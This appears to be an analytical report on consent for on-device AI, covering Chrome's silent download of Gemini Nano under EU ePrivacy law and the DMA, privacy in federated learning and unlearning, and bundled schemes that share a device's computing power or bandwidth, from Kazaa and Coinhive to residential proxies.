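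In *DMA* (2026), the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) asked the European Commission to let Android owners delete AI components completely and recover the storage space. Google would need their explicit consent before reinstalling, reactivating or updating a component. Requiring consent for reinstallation seems right, since someone who deletes a component has shown that they don't want it. Requiring consent for every update is harder to defend, because an owner who kept the component but ignored the request would be left with a faulty version.

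The FSFE made its request under the EU's Digital Markets Act, in a case about how far Google must open Android to other companies' AI services. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* gives 16 July 2026 as the date of the final decision, which covers 11 Android features. The case rests on Article 6(7), which covers developers' access. Article 6(3) covers uninstalling apps, so this case was not the most promising place to seek a right of removal.

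### Article 5(3), step by step

Hanff's main legal claim is that Google broke Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, the rule behind cookie banners. It requires anyone who stores or accesses information on a user's terminal equipment, meaning a connected device such as a phone or laptop, to get the user's consent unless one of two exceptions applies.

The word "information" covers more than personal data. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in 2019 in *Planet49*, a case about cookies on a lottery website, reasoning that the rule protects people's devices from intrusion whether or not the data are personal. Model weights therefore count as information, even though they contain nothing about the device's owner.

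Chrome's download also counts as storage. Under the European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) Guidelines 2/2023, finalised in October 2024, information counts as stored regardless of its amount or how long it stays on the device. A company that instructs software on the device to store something is responsible for storing it. Google therefore can't easily argue that the owner's browser saved the file.

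Under the guidelines, a website also gains access to information on a device when its code makes the browser calculate something there and the result goes back to a server, even though the calculation was local. If an owner uses Chrome's model to rewrite an email and nothing leaves the laptop, nobody else has gained access to anything, and the only question is whether Google had permission to store the model. If a shopping site runs the same model on what a visitor types and collects the output, the site needs the visitor's consent or an exception of its own.

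Consent here has the same meaning as in the GDPR, so a switch that is already on when the owner first sees it doesn't count as consent.

The consent requirement has two exceptions. One is for transmitting a communication, which is irrelevant here. The other is for storage that is strictly necessary to provide an online service that the user has explicitly requested. An owner who clicks "Help me write" for the first time has requested a service, and if that service runs on the device, it needs the model. Chrome could then download the weights without asking separately. This reasoning doesn't cover the download on Hanff's Mac, where nobody had clicked anything.

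The model may not meet the demanding "strictly necessary" test, because Chrome still works as a browser without it. Chrome doesn't install the model on computers that are too weak for it, and deletes it when space is short. Google could argue that the owner requested a browser and that a modern browser includes protection from scams, which is a reasonable description of what people expect. That argument is stronger for owners who have chosen Enhanced Protection, a safety mode to which Google added AI detection in 2025, because they explicitly asked for extra security.

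On this reading, Hanff has a strong case about the writing and website tools and a weaker one about scam detection. His GDPR claims are less certain because they depend on showing that Chrome's hardware checks or the model's later use involve personal data for which Google is responsible. Malwarebytes noted in May that no court had tested any of these claims.

### Security update or separate product?

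A strict reading of Article 5(3) would require consent for every automatic update too, because updates also store information on a device. The directive has no express exception for security fixes. In 2021 the EU's member states proposed one as part of a new ePrivacy Regulation. It would have allowed security updates without consent if they did not change privacy settings and users were told in advance and could postpone them. The Commission abandoned the regulation in 2025.

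Few people would want their browser to ask before installing every security patch. An unpatched browser can expose its user to theft and may help criminals attack other people, and most users can't judge whether a particular patch is needed. If AI models are like security patches in these ways, asking before installing them would be pointless too.

Hanff's log records that while Chrome was unpacking Gemini Nano, it was also unpacking an update to its list of revoked certificates, which are websites' proofs of identity that the browser should no longer trust. The list does one job, which the browser already did, and nobody has a sensible reason to refuse the update. Gemini Nano can detect scams, but it also writes text, summarises pages and takes requests from websites. Some owners don't want these features or would rather use another company's model. Because Gemini Nano adds several optional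 features and more than doubles the browser's size, it is closer to a separate product, even if one of its uses is security.

Scam detection is still the best argument for installing a model in advance. The model for a writing tool can be downloaded when someone first clicks on the tool, but a scam warning has to work on the first fraudulent page the owner visits. If Google had shipped a small model only for scam detection, it could fairly have treated that model as part of the browser's defences. Instead, Google used one general model for everything, so owners could not have the security benefit without features they might refuse.

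The other objection to asking is that prompts for every component would add to the requests people click away, as cookie banners have. Hanff suggests asking less often, with either one question before the first download, which the owner can accept or skip, or no download until the owner first uses an AI feature. With the second method, people who never use the features never see a prompt.

A 4 GB download takes about eleven minutes at 50 megabits a second, and someone who wanted help with a short email may have given up by then. Google could reduce the problem by offering the download when the owner first sets up Chrome. A sensible general rule would be to ask the owner before installing a component that is unusually large, adds a purpose the owner wouldn't expect, or lets other parties use the device. Under this rule, Chrome would ask before installing Gemini Nano, which meets all three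 conditions, but wouldn't need to ask about a certificate list, which meets none.

Chrome has even more reason to ask before reinstalling a model that the user has deleted. Programs often restore missing files because a missing file usually means something has gone wrong, but people rarely delete a 4 GB model by accident, and Chrome could ask whether they want it back. Even someone who thinks Solove's weaker form of consent is enough for a low-risk model should object to restoring it without asking, because owners reasonably expect a program not to undo their decisions.

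### Enforcement and the proposed Article 88a

No regulator or court appears to have ruled on the Chrome download by early December 2026. The most closely related lawsuit, which began on 1 December, is about AI features in Google's products for schools, not the model in Chrome. American parents and students want a federal court in Texas to make Google disable those features, according to Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting*.

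One obstacle in Europe is that different authorities enforce the two privacy laws. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main EU office takes the lead, which for many American technology companies means Ireland. The ePrivacy Directive has no lead-authority system. One complaint concerned Anthropic's Claude Desktop, which had written configuration files into several browsers. According to That Privacy Guy, Malta's regulator sent the GDPR part to Ireland and said that its own ePrivacy powers were "limited to entities established in Malta".

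If other regulators took that view, people in a small country might have no local authority to complain to about software from abroad. France's regulator has been bolder, fining Google €100 million over cookies in 2020 under the French version of Article 5(3). A French court upheld the decision, but Google has a subsidiary in France, which helped give the regulator jurisdiction.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology laws that would move part of Article 5(3) into the GDPR as a new Article 88a.

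| | Article 5(3), in force | Article 88a, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Any information on a user's device | Personal data on an individual's device |
| When consent is unnecessary | To transmit a communication; when strictly necessary for a service the user explicitly requested | To transmit a communication; to provide a requested service; to keep the service or device secure; to measure a service's own audience |
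| After a refusal | No specific rule | No new request for the same purpose for at least six months |
| Who enforces it | Each country's ePrivacy authority | GDPR authorities, with one taking the lead |

Model weights are not personal data, so they would seem to stay under the old rule. Strangely, a company could then store a tracking cookie without consent if it was necessary for security, but could not use the same exception for a model that detects scams.

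The wording leaves some doubt, however, because Article 5(3) would also cease to apply to information that leads to the processing of personal data. Google could argue that a model leads to such processing because owners will use it on their own messages and the pages they visit. The weights would then come under Article 88a, and Google could use the security exception for scam detection, though not for help with writing. A regulator could reply that a stored model processes nothing until someone runs it, and that many owners never will. The proposal would be clearer if it dealt with software separately from data about people.

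Article 88a is unlikely to settle the matter soon. *AI*, an article by the Austrian privacy group noyb, describes a leaked proposal on AI companies' interests that Ireland put to the other member states while holding the EU's rotating presidency in the second half of 2026. Governments were therefore still negotiating over data protection and AI, and they may yet rewrite or drop Article 88a. For now, Article 5(3) applies to both cookies and model weights. A company that wants to store either without asking has to show that the user requested a service that strictly needs it.

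## Consent to training a shared model with one's data

A model such as Gemini Nano can run without sending anything off the device. Federated learning, however, requires devices to send back information derived from their owners' typing, speech or photos. Before agreeing to this, an owner would want to know how much of their data an outsider could recover from that information and what the finished model is for.

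### One round of training

In each round of federated learning, a coordinator sends the current model to some phones, the phones train it on their owners' data, and the coordinator averages the results. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the first large systems, which Google built for Android phones. An app such as a keyboard stores recent examples on the phone, and the phone contacts the coordinator only while it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as Wi-Fi. The coordinator picks a few hundred phones, out of perhaps tens of thousands that are ready, and tells the others when to try again. If an owner unplugs a chosen phone or starts using it, training stops on that phone. If too few results arrive in time, the coordinator abandons the round.

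The standard method of averaging gives more influence to phones with more examples:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of phones, $w_k$ is the set of weights on phone $k$ after local training, $n_k$ is the number of examples on that phone, and $n$ is the total number of examples. Suppose three phones take part and one of the model's weights starts at 0.50.

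| Phone | Examples | Share of total | Weight after local training | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.33 |

The last column adds up to 0.52, which becomes the new shared weight. Phone A changed the weight most, but it had little effect because it had the fewest examples. The coordinator does the same sum for every weight in the model. Gboard's language models had between 2.4 and 6.4 million weights in 2023 (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*).

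### What an update can reveal

To train the model, a phone calculates a gradient, which lists how a small change in each weight would affect the model's errors on the owner's text. The phone computes its update from this gradient, so the update contains traces of the text.

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed how to turn a gradient back into the data that produced it. The attacker needs one victim's gradient and a copy of the model, which every participant has. They start with random data and calculate the gradient it would produce. They then adjust the data, but not the model, until this gradient matches the victim's. By then the data closely resembles the victim's. The attack recovered images that were almost identical to the originals apart from a few stray pixels, and it recovered three test sentences with only small errors.

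That attack needs the gradient of a single participant, or a small batch of examples. A coordinator averages many updates, and until recently no participant could recover other people's exact sentences from the average. In November, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) did so in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*. Their attacker is an ordinary participant who follows the rules, compares the shared model before and after a round to work out the average update, and subtracts their own contribution.

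The remainder shows which words the other participants used. The attacker assembles these words into likely sentences, calculates the gradient each sentence would have produced, and checks whether the average contains it. After finding some real sentences, the attacker subtracts their gradients too, which makes the remaining ones easier to find. In one test, four participants contributed 32 sentences each. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly, and seven more passes raised the total to 100, with no false ones.

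The attack shows that averaging alone doesn't guarantee privacy, but not that strangers can read what people type into Gboard. A group of four participants is more like a few hospitals training a model together than a keyboard with thousands of phones in each round. Recovery fell towards zero as the researchers averaged more text, and with longer passages a third of the sentences that the attack accepted were wrong. The attack also works fully on only one family of language models.

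### Secure aggregation and differential privacy

Secure aggregation hides each phone's update from the coordinator while letting it calculate the total. In a simplified version, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. Phones A, B and C changed the weight by +0.20, −0.10 and +0.05. Suppose A and B agree on 7, A and C on 4, and B and C on 9. A then sends 11.20, B sends 1.90 and C sends −12.95. The coordinator can't work out any phone's update from these numbers, but they add up to 0.15, the correct total. The full protocol uses whole numbers and still works when phones drop out.

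Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) note in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* that secure aggregation depends on the server and enough of the phones following the protocol. It also makes training slower. Only two of the more than twenty Gboard models that Xu and colleagues describe used it. For the others, phone owners relied on Google to average the updates immediately and restrict its staff's access to them. Secure aggregation also would not stop the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues, which needs only the average of the updates.

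Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about any one phone from the average or the finished model. The coordinator first sets a maximum size for updates, and each phone shrinks, or "clips", any update that exceeds it. With a maximum of 0.10, phone A's change of +0.20 becomes +0.10. The coordinator then adds random noise to the total. In Gboard, at least 6,500 phones took part in each round, and the noise was typically seven times as large as the most that any one phone could contribute. That is enough to hide one phone's contribution but barely changes an average over thousands. Gboard also stops weighting updates by number of examples, so a heavy typist counts no more than anyone else.

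Noise is less practical with fewer participants. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, adding enough noise to stop the attack cut an image classifier's accuracy from 76.3% to 45.3%. Shrikanth and colleagues found that every level of noise they tried reduced exact recovery to zero, while clipping without noise made no difference.

The strength of the guarantee depends on a number called epsilon (ε). For any result that training might produce,

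$$P(\text{result with the person's data}) \le e^{\varepsilon} \times P(\text{same result without it}) + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny allowance, $10^{-10}$ for Gboard. At an ε of 0.1, a person's participation can make a result at most about 11% more likely. At an ε of 1, it can make the result 2.7 times as likely.

Xu and colleagues give ε values from 5.13 to 9.56 for seven Gboard models that choose between candidate words. Suppose a model trained without someone's phone had a one-in-a-million chance of suggesting that person's door code. If their phone had taken part, the chance could be as high as about one in 6,000 at an ε of 5.13, or one in 70 at 9.56. The real risk is probably far lower, because the formula gives an upper limit that holds even against an attacker who knows everyone else's data. Still, an owner who hears that a keyboard uses differential privacy learns little about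 how well it protects them unless they also know ε. The guarantee also covers each device separately, so someone who types on both a phone and a tablet gets less protection.

### Gboard now uploads the typing itself

Google has since put a different design into production for Gboard. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that phones using this design encrypt their training examples and upload them to Google's servers, rather than training on the device. The training runs on those servers in trusted execution environments, which are sealed parts of a computer that even the company operating it is not supposed to be able to see into.

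Before uploading, the phone checks a public log that lists the programs allowed to use the data. A service running in the same kind of sealed hardware gives the decryption key only to those programs. Outsiders can read the programs and confirm that they add the promised noise.

The new system reaches more people and needs less noise. For a Japanese model, the old system trained on 8.5 million phones over 38 days, while the new one collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days. The new system's English model did about as well as the existing one on typing speed and corrections while using a third of the privacy budget, measured on a scale related to ε. A standard conversion puts the new model's ε at most at about 4.7, compared with 8.3 for the old one.

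In most respects owners are better protected than before, since nobody outside Google could check what the old server did. But what they type now leaves the phone. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current sealed hardware has known limitations. An attacker who got past it could read the text directly, without having to reconstruct it from an update.

Google still calls this federated learning. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) redefined the term around privacy and control, and the new definition does not require training on the device. Engineers may find that definition useful, but an owner who joined because their words would stay on the phone has not agreed to upload them. Under the reasonable-user test in *Calhoun*, agreeing to a statement that typing stays on the phone would probably not count as consent to an upload, even one that experts considered safer.

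### Asking first or enrolling by default

*Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes an opt-in system at Apple in which a device takes part only if its owner has joined the company's data collection programme. If the owner leaves, the device deletes its stored examples and stops recording new ones. Owners can check in the privacy settings what the device has sent. In April 2025, Apple still relied on opt-in consent, saying it would study how people use its AI features only on devices whose owners had chosen to share analytics.

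Google's papers are less clear about defaults. Paulik and colleagues noted that Bonawitz and colleagues described no such opt-in. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Gboard users control participation through the settings, and Daly and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that owners "can still opt out". That wording suggests that phones take part by default, but it isn't proof, because Apple's engineers also write of opting out of a programme that people must first join.

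Google tested Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC), a proposed replacement for advertising cookies, on Chrome users without asking them for consent. On 30 March 2021 it began switching FLoC on for about 0.5% of users in ten countries, including the United States, India and Brazil. Each browser used its owner's recent browsing history to assign them to a numbered group of people with similar habits, and websites in the trial could request the group's number. Despite FLoC's name, the trial did not use federated learning to form the groups. At first, people could leave only by blocking third-party cookies, which few would have thought to do without knowing about the trial. Google excluded EU countries because of doubts about data protection law, ended the trial in July and abandoned FLoC in January 2022.

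Companies have legitimate reasons to prefer enrolment by default. Paulik and colleagues note that people who opt in may differ from those who don't, so a model trained on their data may work less well for everyone else. A smaller pool also weakens privacy for those who join. Xu and colleagues calculate that with a million phones and 6,500 used in each round, a phone can go at most about 153 rounds before the coordinator has to use it again. If only a fifth of owners joined, that limit would fall to about 30. When phones take part more often, the coordinator has to add more noise to give the same privacy guarantee.

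Losing phones when owners decline matters for languages with few speakers, but it is a weak excuse for Japanese or English. Gboard's old system trained a Japanese model on less than a quarter of the available phones, so a system of that size could still work if many owners declined. For smaller languages, Google could explain the problem and ask people to help, and some would gladly agree.

### "The data never leave the device, so no consent is needed"

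Companies and hospitals are tempted to treat federated learning as a way round consent. The argument has three premises:

1. The raw data stay on the device.
2. What leaves the device reveals nothing about its owner.
3. People need to consent only when information about them goes to someone else.

The first premise is true of the system that Bonawitz and colleagues built, but not of Gboard's new one. Whether the second is true depends on the safeguards. It is close to true for an average over thousands of phones with plenty of noise added, but false for an unprotected update from one phone. FLoC also kept the browsing history on the user's computer, but gave websites a summary of it.

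In June 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, and Spain's data protection agency published a briefing titled *Federated Learning*. The briefing accepts that reconstructing data from model updates is difficult and often impossible, but advises companies to assess each system and not to assume that updates are anonymous.

The third premise is wrong even when the other two are true. According to the EDPS briefing, processing personal data on someone's device still requires a legal basis under the GDPR. That basis need not be consent, but Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive may still require consent. A keyboard maker that trains a model on someone's phone and collects the resulting update seems to gain access to information on the device, just as a shopping site does when it collects the output of Chrome's model. The exception for strictly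 necessary access is unlikely to apply, because a keyboard can work without training a shared model.

People can also object for reasons unrelated to leaks. Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI*, imagine a patient, James, with a history of body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. He discovers that his hospital has used his records to train a model that scores the attractiveness of people who have had nose surgery. An administrator tells him that the hospital didn't need his consent because it had shared no data. But James objects that his records helped to build something he considers harmful, and keeping them private doesn't address that objection.

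Hatherley and colleagues also give reasons for requiring less consent. Many patients will accept less control over their data when research benefits the public, and some ethicists think that people who benefit from earlier research have a duty to contribute. Gboard users likewise benefit from what other people have typed. But the medical argument applies to low-risk research in the public interest, and a company improving its product has a weaker claim on people's help. That claim might justify asking device owners to join, or even asking twice, but not enrolling them without telling them.

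### "Consent to improve the keyboard covers any model built from it"

Suppose an owner has clearly agreed to let a company learn from their typing to improve its keyboard. The company now wants to use the resulting model elsewhere, and argues as follows:

1. The owner agreed to let the company learn from their typing.
2. The model is a product of that learning.
3. Permission to learn from someone's data covers any use of what the company learned.

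The owner said that the company could learn from their typing to improve the keyboard, and the first premise leaves out half of that. The second is true. The third would make the stated purpose meaningless, and the GDPR requires consent to be specific for this reason.

Users don't need to be asked for consent again for every new use of a shared model. Xu and colleagues explain that Gboard's next-word models also power a feature that suggests longer phrases, which anyone who agreed to better typing suggestions would expect. Using the same model to guess which users are depressed, or to choose adverts for them, would be a different purpose even if no individual's text could leak.

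Some uses fall between these, and a company might sincerely call them improvement. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that shares parts with the new Gboard one but produces statistics about how people use generative AI. Daly and colleagues are also exploring how to generate synthetic data, which are artificial examples that resemble real ones. Synthetic text based on people's typing could train almost any language model, so a company that produced it under a permission to improve the keyboard would be stretching that permission very far.

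Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change a model. When that limit, ε, is small, defenders of reuse have a strong argument that the company can put the model to a new use without that person losing privacy. Their argument that the person hardly contributed to the new use is less convincing, because the same is true of each participant, yet the model could not exist without all of them together. Similarly, voters know that one vote rarely decides an election, but they would still object if someone gave theirs to another candidate.

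Google has some checks on reuse. Zhang and colleagues say that every new use of federated learning in Gboard goes through an internal privacy review. This may catch bad ideas, but a company can't consent for its users. The new system's public list of permitted programs is more promising, because Google can't run an unlisted program on data that a phone has already uploaded. A company could tie consent to that list and ask users again before adding a program with a new purpose. But the list doesn't control what happens to a model once it leaves the sealed hardware, so the company would also need to promise where it will use the model.

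Even an honest company may be unable to tell owners everything about the model they are helping to build. AI models are often called black boxes because nobody can fully explain why they give a particular output. Hatherley and colleagues argue that federated learning adds a second black box, which they call federation opacity, because nobody can inspect all the data that went into the model. When hospitals train a model together, each can check only its own records, and the developer can check none of them. This makes it harder to find biased or deliberately corrupted data, or to work out who contributed it when a model harms a patient.

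Being unable to check all the training data matters less for a keyboard than for a medical model. Google can compare keyboard models by trying them on millions of phones, and a bad suggestion delays the typist only briefly. A hidden bias in a medical model could affect treatment, so a hospital asking patients to contribute data should tell them that nobody will be able to check all of the data used. The EDPS briefing is more optimistic, suggesting that federated learning simplifies consent because the data stay under the person's control. That would be true if phones showed owners each training task and let them refuse it. Apple's privacy settings do part of this by showing what a device has sent.

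### Withdrawing from a model

An owner can leave future rounds by changing a setting, but removing what their phone has already contributed is much harder. Suppose the owner of phone A withdraws after the round in the table. If the coordinator had kept all three results, it could average B and C alone and get 0.50 instead of 0.52. But the next group of phones has already started training from 0.52, and every later round builds on their results. To remove A's influence exactly, the coordinator would have to repeat all the training since that round without A, and many of the other phones would be offline or would have deleted the examples they used.

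Researchers are looking for quicker methods, which they call federated unlearning. According to the survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026), the main difficulty is that the coordinator never had the data, so it has to estimate their effect from indirect evidence such as past updates, and may remove only part of it. *PrivEraserVerify* (Goswami, 2026) proposes storing selected past updates and using them to reconstruct the model without the person who left. On image, handwriting and medical datasets, this was up to two to three times as fast as retraining.

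That speedup is useful when a hospital leaves a project, but retraining would still be far too slow for a keyboard. At three times the speed, repeating the 38 days of training for Gboard's Japanese model would take almost two weeks, and more people would leave in the meantime. Storing old updates also undermines other protections. Bonawitz and colleagues designed their server to save nothing until it had combined the updates, so that nobody could steal individual ones, and secure aggregation prevents the coordinator from seeing them separately.

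Owners would also need a way to tell whether the unlearning had worked, since the model on their phone would look much the same either way. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) argues that verification should be part of the process from the start and sets out a framework for it. Goswami's method includes a fingerprint that participants can check.

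Differential privacy is a partial solution because it makes the finished model similar to one trained without the person's data. If ε is small enough, little of that person's influence remains to be unlearned, but an ε of 9.56 is too large to support that claim.

The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, makes a similar distinction in law. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting anyone's data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant. The GDPR does not apply to an anonymous model, so a person who withdraws has no claim to have it changed. If a model is not anonymous and the company trained it unlawfully, a regulator can even order the company to delete it.

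Gboard's new system, unlike the old one, leaves time for real withdrawal. Several days can pass between a phone's upload and the start of training, while the owner's examples are stored on the server as a separate encrypted file. Google could let owners delete that file if the phone kept some way of identifying it. Once training starts, they would be in the same position as the owner of phone A.

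## Consent to lending a device's power and bandwidth

Compute sharing uses the device owner's electricity and bandwidth for someone else's benefit. Volunteers have knowingly donated both since the 1990s, and their arrangements are a useful standard for judging compute-sharing schemes bundled into other products.

### Volunteer computing

In volunteer computing, people donate spare processor time to research. SETI@home, which began in 1999, used this donated time to search radio telescope recordings for signals from other civilisations. Its developers at the University of California, Berkeley, later built BOINC, a program that many research projects share. BOINC does nothing until the computer's owner picks a project. The owner can then limit how much of the processor it uses, which hours it runs, and whether it works on battery power or while someone is using the computer. Owners can quit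 without losing any other service, because BOINC has no other function.

Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, gives volunteers a little less choice. They can pick a disease to support, but the project's servers assign each machine its simulation. Few volunteers could check a particular job anyway, so they agree to a category of work and trust the scientists to stay within it.

In March 2007, a Sony update added Folding@home to the PlayStation 3's menu, but the console ran no calculations for the project until its owner opened the program. Bundling is therefore compatible with good consent, as long as the owner decides whether the software runs.

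The person who agrees to lend a machine must also have the right to lend it. David McOwen, who looked after computers at a state college in Georgia, installed a volunteer computing program on them without permission. The state prosecuted him and put the cost of the bandwidth at more than $400,000. The case ended in January 2002 with a year's probation and $2,100 in restitution. The gap between the two sums illustrates how hard it is to value borrowed computing, a problem that also arose in the later cases against Google.

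### Bundled sharing from Kazaa to Coinhive

In early 2002 Brilliant Digital Entertainment was distributing extra network software with Kazaa, a program that millions of people used to swap music. Brilliant planned to activate the software later and sell other companies the use of people's storage, bandwidth and processors. Under its terms, users allowed this "without the right of compensation". After CNET drew attention to the software that April, Brilliant's chief executive, Kevin Bermeister, said the company would ask people before using their machines. No court appears to have ruled on the terms, but Bermeister's promise suggests that even Brilliant thought it unwise to rely on them.

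The E-Sports Entertainment Association (ESEA) ran leagues for Counter-Strike players, who had to install its anti-cheating program to compete. For about two weeks in April 2013, the program also used idle players' graphics cards, without asking them, to mine Bitcoin (do calculations that earn the digital currency). The mining earned about $3,700 from some 14,000 computers. ESEA blamed an employee. In November 2013 it agreed to a $1 million settlement with New Jersey's attorney general, but had to pay only $325,000 if it kept to the terms.

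ESEA's mining earned about 26 cents per computer. At the electricity price in *LLMersion*, about 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, a graphics card drawing an extra 150 watts uses 26 cents of electricity in about ten hours. Many players probably paid more for the extra electricity than the mining earned from their computers, so it was a bad bargain whether or not they had agreed to it.

Coinhive, launched in September 2017, gave website owners a short script that used visitors' browsers to mine a cryptocurrency called Monero while the page was open. The site kept 70% of the proceeds and Coinhive took the rest. Some sites presented this as an alternative to adverts, but many didn't tell visitors, and criminals planted the script on sites they had hacked. Coinhive then released a version that asked visitors for permission first. In early 2018 Malwarebytes counted about 40,000 connections a day to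 that version and about 3 million to the version that didn't ask. The larger count included hacked sites, so it doesn't show how many legitimate site owners chose not to ask. Coinhive closed in March 2019.

In January 2022, Japan's Supreme Court acquitted a web designer who had been prosecuted for putting Coinhive on his site. The court accepted that the script ran against visitors' intentions, since they had no way of knowing about it. But it did not consider the script improper enough to be criminal, because the effect on visitors' processors was slight and comparable to that of online adverts.

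The court decided that this particular use, though visitors had not consented to it, was too minor to punish as a crime. American regulators have concentrated on deception. In 2015 the Federal Trade Commission and New Jersey acted against the makers of Prized, a rewards app that secretly mined cryptocurrency on phones, partly because the makers had promised that it contained no malware. Under either approach, a company that openly asks users for permission faces little legal risk.

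### Lending a connection to AI companies

Recent bundled schemes mostly borrow the user's internet connection. AI companies collect huge amounts of text and images from the web, but many websites block automated requests from data centres. A request sent through a home connection looks like an ordinary visit, so companies pay for access to networks of household connections, known as residential proxies. Devices in these networks fetch web pages and do not run AI models, so the networks are good evidence of how companies ask people to lend a connection, but not of how anyone would ask them to let their devices run AI models.

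In July 2025, John Tuckner of the security firm Secure Annex reported on Mellowtel, code that developers can add to browser extensions. According to Winaero, he found it in 245 extensions for Chrome, Edge and Firefox, with over 909,000 installations in total. When a remote server sends a task, the extension loads a web page in an invisible frame and passes the contents to an outside service. TechRadar's *Nearly a million browsers affected by more malicious browser extensions* explains that the extensions had unrelated purposes, such as managing bookmarks or making speakers louder, and also disabled some of the browser's security protections. Tuckner linked Mellowtel to Olostep, a company that sells large-scale web scraping.

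Mellowtel presents itself as an ethical alternative to intrusive adverts. Its founder told Ars Technica that the library shares users' bandwidth without collecting personal data, and that developers receive 55% of the revenue. Mellowtel describes sharing as opt-in, but it relies on each developer to ask users. According to a Risky Bulletin article, it also told developers they could earn money from users' "unused bandwidth". Some developers removed the code after browser makers began to crack down, but only from 22 of the 243 extensions counted in that article when it was published.

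Bright Data, which sells access to what it calls the world's largest residential proxy network, has a more developed system for asking for consent. Makers of phone and TV apps can build its software kit into their apps. For Include Security's *The Smart TV in Your LivingRoom Is a Node* (2026), an independent researcher called Buchodi took apart the iPhone version of the kit and recorded 30 days of its traffic. The evidence about TVs is less direct. It comes from the platforms Bright Data supports, earlier reporting and a public list of partners. A company's presence on that list shows only that it may have worked with Bright Data at some point.

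Petflix, one of the TV apps for Roku devices, had an opt-in screen that offered the app free with fewer adverts if the owner let Bright Data "occasionally" use the device's spare resources and internet address to download public web data. The screen named Bright Data and stated that the address was the only personal information involved. The screen was far clearer than a clause in Kazaa's terms.

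But it left out much that an owner would want to know. The kit's settings allowed up to 200 GB of traffic a month over Wi-Fi. Bright Data told The Hacker News (2026) that average use is around 50 MB a day, or 1.5 GB a month. If so, the limit is more than 130 times the average. Most devices may never come near it, but few people would expect "occasionally" to mean up to 200 GB a month.

Under the iPhone settings for Bright Data's kit, a phone could have "free resources" even while its owner was using it. The kit could carry traffic while the screen was on or the owner was on a call, provided that the battery was above 20% and the processor and memory were not too busy. In Uzbekistan and Oman, the battery limit was 1%. Bright Data said these were old temporary rules that it had since removed. The kit's traffic also bypassed any VPN, a service many people use to hide their internet address.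 Bright Data said this was a bug that it was fixing.

Bright Data's chief executive, Or Lenchner, says that owners in its network "understood what they were saying yes to". The company says that they can opt out in two steps and still use the app, and it points to independent audits. If so, owners are free to refuse, and the remaining weakness is how well they understand what they are accepting. Someone who agrees using a TV remote may understand that a company will download web pages, but not that paying customers choose the pages or that the requests will appear to come from their home.

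Bright Data's history gives owners some reason for caution. It grew out of the company behind Hola VPN, which in 2015 was selling its free users' bandwidth at $20 a gigabyte. At that price, 1.5 GB a month would bring in $30. Prices and practices have changed since, but the example shows that bandwidth can be worth a good deal to someone else even when lending it costs the owner almost nothing.

### The cost of a nightly task

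Lending a processor costs the owner more than lending a little bandwidth, because every hour of work adds to the electricity bill. Suppose a program adds 100 watts to a computer's power use for 8 hours a night:

$$0.1\ \text{kW} \times 8\ \text{hours} \times 365 = 292\ \text{kWh a year}$$

At the price used above, this costs about $49 a year. At 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is normal in parts of Europe, it costs about $88. The cost is higher for a computer that would otherwise be asleep, because its owner also pays for keeping it awake. In winter, the computer's heat may offset some of the cost in an electrically heated home, but in summer an air conditioner has to use more electricity to remove that heat.

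Documented cases of AI models running on processors borrowed through bundled software are hard to find. A "compute policy" circulating online for blendOS, a Linux-based operating system, reads as a parody and is not evidence that anyone does this.

On an earnings call in October 2025, Elon Musk proposed something similar for cars, using parked Teslas for inference. He said that if 100 million cars could each supply a kilowatt, they would provide 100 gigawatts, with the power and cooling already in place. As of early December 2026, this still appears to be only a proposal, with no published terms for owners.

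A car working at one kilowatt for 8 hours a night would use 2,920 kWh a year, which would cost about $490. If the car were not plugged in, each night's work would take 8 kWh from the battery, about a tenth of the capacity of a typical large one. Someone who bought a car with a powerful computer for driving has not agreed to any of this. Tesla would need to tell owners who pays for the power, how much charge it will leave in the battery, and whether the extra use affects the warranty.

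### Google's use of cellular data

The law has not yet dealt with a bundled AI task of this kind. The closest large test concerns mobile data. In August 2019, Android users in California sued Google in state court in a class action, *Csupo v. Google*. Users in the rest of the country followed in November 2020 with a federal case, *Taylor v. Google*. Both groups complained that idle phones, with every app closed, sent information to Google over the cellular network and used up data their owners had paid for. They argued that Google could have waited for Wi-Fi. MediaPost's *Google Must Face Claims It 'Hijacked' Smartphone Data* traces the federal complaint to a 2018 study by Douglas Schmidt of Vanderbilt University, which found that idle Android devices contacted Google hundreds of times a day.

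The plaintiffs sued for conversion, the wrongful use of another person's property, rather than making a privacy claim. Under California law they had to show that they had a right to the property, that Google's use of it conflicted with that right, and that they had suffered damage. Federal judge Virginia DeMarchi dismissed the case because she did not think a data allowance was property. She reasoned that using water, gas or electricity leaves less for other people, but that the complaint had not shown this was true of a cellular network.

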